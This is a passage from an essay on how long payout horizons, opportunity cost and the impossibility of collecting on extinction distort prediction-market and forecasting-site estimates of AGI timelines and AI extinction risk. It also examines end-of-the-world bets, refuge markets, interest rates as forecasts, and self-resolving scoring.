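The longer wait added only 0.72 points of error, compared with about 6 points in a version of Antweiler's model adapted to the experiment. Interest raised the share of wealth in the contract from 17% to 62% and removed, by a rough estimate, 83% of the added error. When Maresca measured the error over all ten rounds instead of at the end, the improvement from interest was smaller and not statistically significant.

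The simulation is good evidence that participation can collapse without prices becoming much less accurate, because a few willing traders can keep the price roughly right. But it probably understates the problem for AGI. Maresca left out cautious traders after a pilot showed that they rarely bought contracts at all. The remaining traders received strong evidence about the true probability without having to research it, and had to make a decision every round. Somebody who might bet against AGI in 2030 has to open an account, research the question and interpret the resolution criteria, and can give up at any point. Two years is also a short wait for a contract on AGI.

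Another proposal is a chain of one-year contracts, each settling at the price of the next, with only the last tied to the event. Traders would get paid every year. But if the whole chain is overpriced, a bet against any contract before the last settles at the next one's inflated price and earns nothing. To profit from the mispricing, a trader still has to hold a position until the last contract settles.

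Manifold has lent users back part of the mana they bet. A user who spends 80 mana on No shares and borrows back 40 can bet the 40 elsewhere and keep the shares. This suits a site where mana can't earn bond interest and the main drawback of a long bet is that it ties up mana the user could use for other bets. The loan also increases the user's risk, since both bets can lose and the user would still owe the 40 mana.

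### Forecasts that lock up no money

Critics sometimes apply the argument to every site that publishes a long-range probability. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tracked nine questions about threats to American democracy between October 2025 and March 2026. The median question moved by 3 percentage points, while political scientists' rating of American democracy fell by 14 points on a 100-point scale. The post attributes the difference largely to opportunity cost, arguing that traders would rather keep their money in a savings account than wait years for a payout.

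One reader replied that this can't apply to Metaculus, where forecasting costs no money, and that Manifold had long offered loans. The objection is decisive for most of the post's evidence, because five of the nine questions were on Manifold, three on Metaculus and only one on Polymarket. At most one of them could have been affected by traders preferring to keep their money in a savings account.

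The reader also pointed out that a change in a probability isn't comparable to a change in a rating, and that the bias would be opposite to the one the post describes, because opportunity cost makes unlikely events look too likely, while the post claims that markets underestimate democratic decline. The experts' rating fell between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the post began tracking the markets. The argument about long horizons may be sound, but the post gives almost no evidence for it.

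For AGI, too, the opportunity-cost argument applies in full only to real-money contracts that pay no interest. It applies much less to Kalshi, and to Manifold only because users could make other bets instead. It doesn't help explain the Metaculus median of November 2030.

A Metaculus forecaster who spends a weekend studying AI progress may wait until the 2030s for the points, and may have left the site by then. Forecasters also can't use the score to improve in the meantime. The long wait gives them a reason to put in less work and to leave old forecasts unchanged. It doesn't give them a reason to shade forecasts towards 50%, because the scoring rule still favours honesty.

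That makes the number noisier and slower to respond to news, and the delay biases it if the news keeps pointing the same way. Still, the median AGI date moved earlier by more than two years between February and July 2026, so enough people were revising their forecasts to shift it.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 essay by a developer of the play-money site PlayMoney, suggests rewarding people in the short term for long-term forecasts and giving more weight to forecasters who have done well on questions that settle soon. It assumes that skill at near-term questions carries over to distant ones. Metaculus's forecast weighted by track record did much better than its ordinary one on AI questions six months before they settled, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet been able to check this for AI forecasts made ten years ahead.

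## Why nobody can collect on human extinction

A winning bet on AGI by 2030 may take years to pay out, but nobody can collect on a winning bet on human extinction. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Refuge Markets*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that if the world ends, "no one is left afterward to collect on bets".

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone before 2030, and Yes costs 20 cents. A trader who puts the risk at 50% still has no selfish reason to buy Yes, because it pays only if the trader is dead. But the trader does have a reason to buy No at 80 cents, because it pays $1 if humanity survives. If enough people trade this way, they push the price of Yes towards zero, whatever they believe about the risk.

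The price of Yes can stay above zero because buying No ties up money. With four years to wait and bonds paying 4% a year, No returns more than bonds only if it costs less than about 85.5 cents, so selfish traders have no reason to bet against Yes when its price is below 14.5 cents. Their own estimates of the risk don't affect this choice, because bonds are also worthless after extinction. A Yes price of 10 cents therefore doesn't show that anyone puts the risk at 10%.

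### What the extinction markets show

Manifold's *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?* stood at 5% in June 2026. Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, a page of trading statistics, lists 1,105 traders for it, more than twice as many as Polymarket's AGI contract had. A similar market for 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. Both markets have many traders, so the argument that nobody can collect on extinction has to be made separately from the complaint about thin trading.

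Defenders, including a member of Manifold's staff, reply that people on a play-money site often trade to get the number right, or to show that they were right, rather than to maximise their mana. Some people must have spent mana on Yes shares that can never pay them. But Yes prices above zero are only weak evidence that traders are sincere. In June 2026, a No share cost 95% of its payout on the 2030 market and would earn about 1.5% a year, while one on the 2100 market cost 86% and would earn about 0.2%. A purely selfish trader would have found better bets elsewhere instead of buying No and pushing the Yes prices towards zero.

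A commenter told Kendiukhov, who had created several markets on AI doom, that such markets are "mana-weighted polls". That seems right, and accepting it means accepting most of the critics' case. Weighting people's opinions by mana makes sense when they earn it by being right, but nobody can earn it by being right about extinction, so the weights reflect, at best, skill at other questions.

The poll also gives inconsistent answers. One Manifold market asks whether any human will be alive on 1 January 2030. Its creator noticed that it gave extinction from any cause a lower probability than another market gave to extinction by AI, and blamed misaligned incentives. The textbook way to exploit this would include buying Yes on the broader question, and no selfish trader wants those shares. (The creator did find one exception: if everyone uploaded their minds to computers, no biological humans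 would remain, and the Yes holders could still collect.)

It is also unclear whether Manifold's numbers are too low. The same creator cited a range of 1% to 6% for extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated such risks. Manifold's 14% is well above that range. The tendency of worried people to trade on these questions may outweigh the incentive to buy No.

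Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, tried to give Yes buyers a reason to trade. His market on extinction by 2030 is due to be cancelled in 2027, but until then gains and losses count in traders' balances, so a Yes buyer can profit if the price rises. The market stood at 21% in September 2023, according to Accrue. When it later stood at 13%, the ordinary 2030 market stood at 5%. Selfish No buyers depressing the ordinary market could explain the gap, but people who share Yudkowsky's views are also more likely to find his market. Traders who bet on next year's price are also betting only on opinion, since no outcome ever corrects that price.

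Metaculus doesn't pay forecasters, but its scoring has the same flaw. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Metaculus question on whether Metaculus will still exist in 2030. According to the question's text, 99% is the best answer for points "no matter of the real probability", because forecasters can't lose points if the site is gone. The text includes a request to forecast in good faith. For the same reason, the best answer for points on an extinction question is the lowest probability the site allows. A Metaculus question by jzima (2017) on human extinction by 2100 stood at 1% in November 2025.

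Some evidence suggests that the forecast on the direct question is too low. The creator of the Manifold market multiplied five Metaculus forecasts: 50% for weak AGI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad transition, 75% that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people, and 40% that extinction follows. The product is a 3.6% chance of extinction from AI this decade, when the direct question gave 1.4% by 2100. The calculation is crude, because a bad transition need not kill anyone. Still, the forecast on the direct question should be higher, because it covers every cause and seventy more years.

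### How the bias reaches AGI contracts

The same incentive can lower the price of a contract that doesn't mention extinction. Call the event E, and let X be extinction before the contract settles. A trader who cares only about futures with survivors ignores what happens to the stake after extinction, since that money would be worthless whether or not the trader had bet it. The highest price worth paying for Yes is then the probability of E given survival:

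P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

Suppose a trader gives AGI a 40% chance, with a 20% risk of extinction if it comes and none otherwise. The overall risk of extinction is 8%, and the break-even price is 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.92, or about 35 cents. Traders who fear AGI more will pay less for the same 40% chance:

| Risk of extinction if AGI comes | Break-even price of Yes on AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 cents |
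| 5% | 39 cents |
| 20% | 35 cents |
| 50% | 25 cents |
| 90% | 6 cents |

If the trader would otherwise have spent the stake before extinction, the price in the 20% case falls further, to 32 cents, because the money would have been worth something whether or not extinction followed.

The formula counts only extinction that happens before settlement. Kalshi's contract settles when OpenAI announces AGI. If the system took another year to kill everyone, Yes holders would already have their money, so P(X given E) would be close to zero and the break-even price would return to 40 cents. The bias therefore has little effect on the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. It matters more on Manifold, where a moderator may wait to settle the market until there is proof that a system meets the standard, and for anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within days of meeting that standard.

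### Bets that pay in advance

Two people who disagree about extinction can still bet on it if the optimist pays first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan announced such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then.

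A larger bet followed in 2024, when Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, on behalf of Greg Colbourn, who supports it. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Caplan has since made a bet with Colbourn too, for $250 up front against $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030 (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan, 2026).

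All three bets double the money, which suggests a break-even probability of 50%. That holds only if money now and money later are worth the same. At a real discount rate r over T years, the pessimist gains only if the probability of doom is above 1 − (1 + r)ᵀ/2:

| Real discount rate | Yudkowsky gains if doom is above | Colbourn gains against Grilo if doom is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
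| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | any probability | 29% |

Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. A pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate should take a loan instead, however likely doom is, because extinction would cancel the loan as well as the bet. For Grilo's bet, the equivalent rate is about 21%.

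The optimist also risks not being repaid. Grilo assumed that 90% of the benefit would materialise and that stocks would return 5% a year after inflation, which made the bet worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of doom below 34%. Grilo's actual estimate was about one in ten million per year. The bet shows whether each person's estimate is above or below a threshold, but very little about how far it is from that threshold.

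Colbourn's side of the bet is even harder to interpret. Colbourn put the chance of doom by the deadline at a little under 50%, but mainly wanted to fund PauseAI and draw attention to the risk. Colbourn also could not get a bank loan without a stable income, and hoped that other investments would more than double. Collateral would reassure the optimist, but a pessimist who locks away $200 to receive $100 has $100 less to spend before the end. The optimist therefore has to trust the pessimist to repay, which keeps these bets few and small.

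### Shelters, smaller disasters and policies

Hanson's own solution was to trade tickets for places in a shelter, which would stay valuable almost until the end. *Refuge Markets* describes a mine stocked with food and power, with room for forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, whose places people could buy in advance. Tickets should cost more for dates when disaster seems likely.

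Ticket prices would also move with interest rates and general wealth. A later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort* on Overcoming Bias, proposes pairing each shelter with an equally spartan resort that offers no protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one shelter ticket would then indicate the risk. Tickets valid only if a government adopts some policy could show whether traders think the policy makes disaster more likely.

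Joshua Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that shelter tickets help only if the shelters work, people have time to reach them, and staff still honour the tickets. Hanson answers that a substantial chance of being let in is enough. That may be true for a pandemic or a nuclear war, but a shelter in a mine is poor protection against an AI that is looking for survivors, so ticket prices would mostly leave out the risk of extinction from AI.

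Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that even if the shelters are good, trading in shelter tickets weeds out only the traders who overestimate the risk. They keep buying tickets they don't use and gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until the disaster happens. Armstrong suggests betting instead on recurring, survivable near misses, such as accidents in biotechnology laboratories or conventional wars between nuclear powers, so that both kinds of mistake cost money.

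For AI, the nearest equivalent is a market on a disaster that kills thousands of people. People who bet yes can collect, but few people trade in these markets. At one point, Manifold's markets gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster before 2029 that kills at least 10,000 people and a 55% chance of one that kills at least 1,000, with fewer than 15 traders on each. It is also unclear how to estimate the chance of extinction from such numbers. Wars and plagues become rarer with size in a fairly regular way, which allows some extrapolation. But some people expect AI to go from killing a handful of people to killing everyone, with no medium-sized disasters in between, so they can accept a low price on those disasters and still be just as worried about extinction.

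A pessimist could also bet on policies that make survival more likely. Suppose a trader gives an AI treaty a 20% chance and puts the risk of extinction before settlement at 10% with the treaty and 40% without it. By the formula above, Yes on the treaty is worth 27 cents to this trader, who is more likely to be alive to collect if there is a treaty. The pessimist therefore has a worthwhile bet, but an observer can't infer a probability of doom from the 27 cents, because it could also reflect a belief that the treaty is more likely.

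### Interest rates as a forecast

A bet paid in advance is a loan, and the market for loans is enormous, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use interest rates to get round both thin trading and the missing payout. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, nor do people who expect AI to make them rich, since an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Both groups lend less and borrow more, which raises interest rates today. Thirty- to fifty-year real rates were low when the three economists first published the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong.

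In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly the sum of people's impatience, the annual probability of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by a number that measures how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable as people get richer. If that number is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 8 percentage points to the rate, and if it is 2, it adds 16.

Extinction alone has a smaller effect. A 50% chance of it within 30 years adds about 2.3 points to the 30-year rate, and a 20% chance adds less than one. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put that rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He treats it as a rough check against forecasts of 10% or 30% growth, and says even a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect. The method is too imprecise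 to distinguish a 1% chance of extinction from Manifold's 14%, and it can't separate doom from prosperity, since both raise the rate.

Several economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on the kind of economic growth. If AI brings new goods worth saving for, such as longer lives, rather than just more of the old ones, people may want to save more. Uncertainty about the future has the same effect. Someone who thinks extinction has a 50% chance also has good reason not to borrow heavily, because they would still have to repay the loan if humanity survives.

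Maresca has built models in which transformative AI can raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The gains can go mainly to owners of risky assets, so the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer.

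The data don't fit the simple prediction either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. In the paper's July 2026 version, long-term yields fall around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stay lower for about six weeks. The fall is concentrated around releases after which Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier.

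In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or a *lower* chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi offer other explanations, including extra saving by the wealthy, a safer US government budget, and Maresca's explanation, and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. They also report Björkegren's finding that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download.

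According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the latest version of the paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish finds that countries with higher expected growth have higher medium-term real interest rates. That supports the link between growth and interest rates in ordinary times. The dispute is over whether the link would hold for a technology that concentrates wealth or kills people. The bond market is too deep for its prices to be dismissed as noise, but even the direction in which they move is ambiguous evidence about AI.

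### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

Another approach scores forecasters against one another instead of against the outcome, so the scores can be settled without waiting to see whether extinction occurs. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, a forecaster's score depends on how close their forecast is to the median forecast of a separate group working on the same question.

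*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns the idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending, and the last forecast is used in place of the actual outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the further they moved the forecast towards the final one, as measured by a logarithmic score. If the previous forecast was 5%, someone who says 10% gains if the last person says 12% and loses if the last person says 5%.

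Forecasters can earn more by being honest because the last person has seen everyone's forecasts and so knows more. A forecaster with real evidence should expect it to persuade the people who come later, so their honest estimate is also their best guess of the final number. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest.

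The usual objection is that forecasters will predict each other. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, 5% is the safe answer whatever the evidence. The design reduces this temptation by paying forecasters only for improving on the previous forecast, so repeating the same number earns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues report that tests of this family of methods have had mixed results, depending partly on how the design handles such repetition and how much effort people make.

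The proof also assumes that all forecasters start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned, which poorly describes the dispute about AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, and their estimates still differed by about a factor of ten. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% but expects the last forecaster to say 3% after hearing every argument earns the most by saying 3%.
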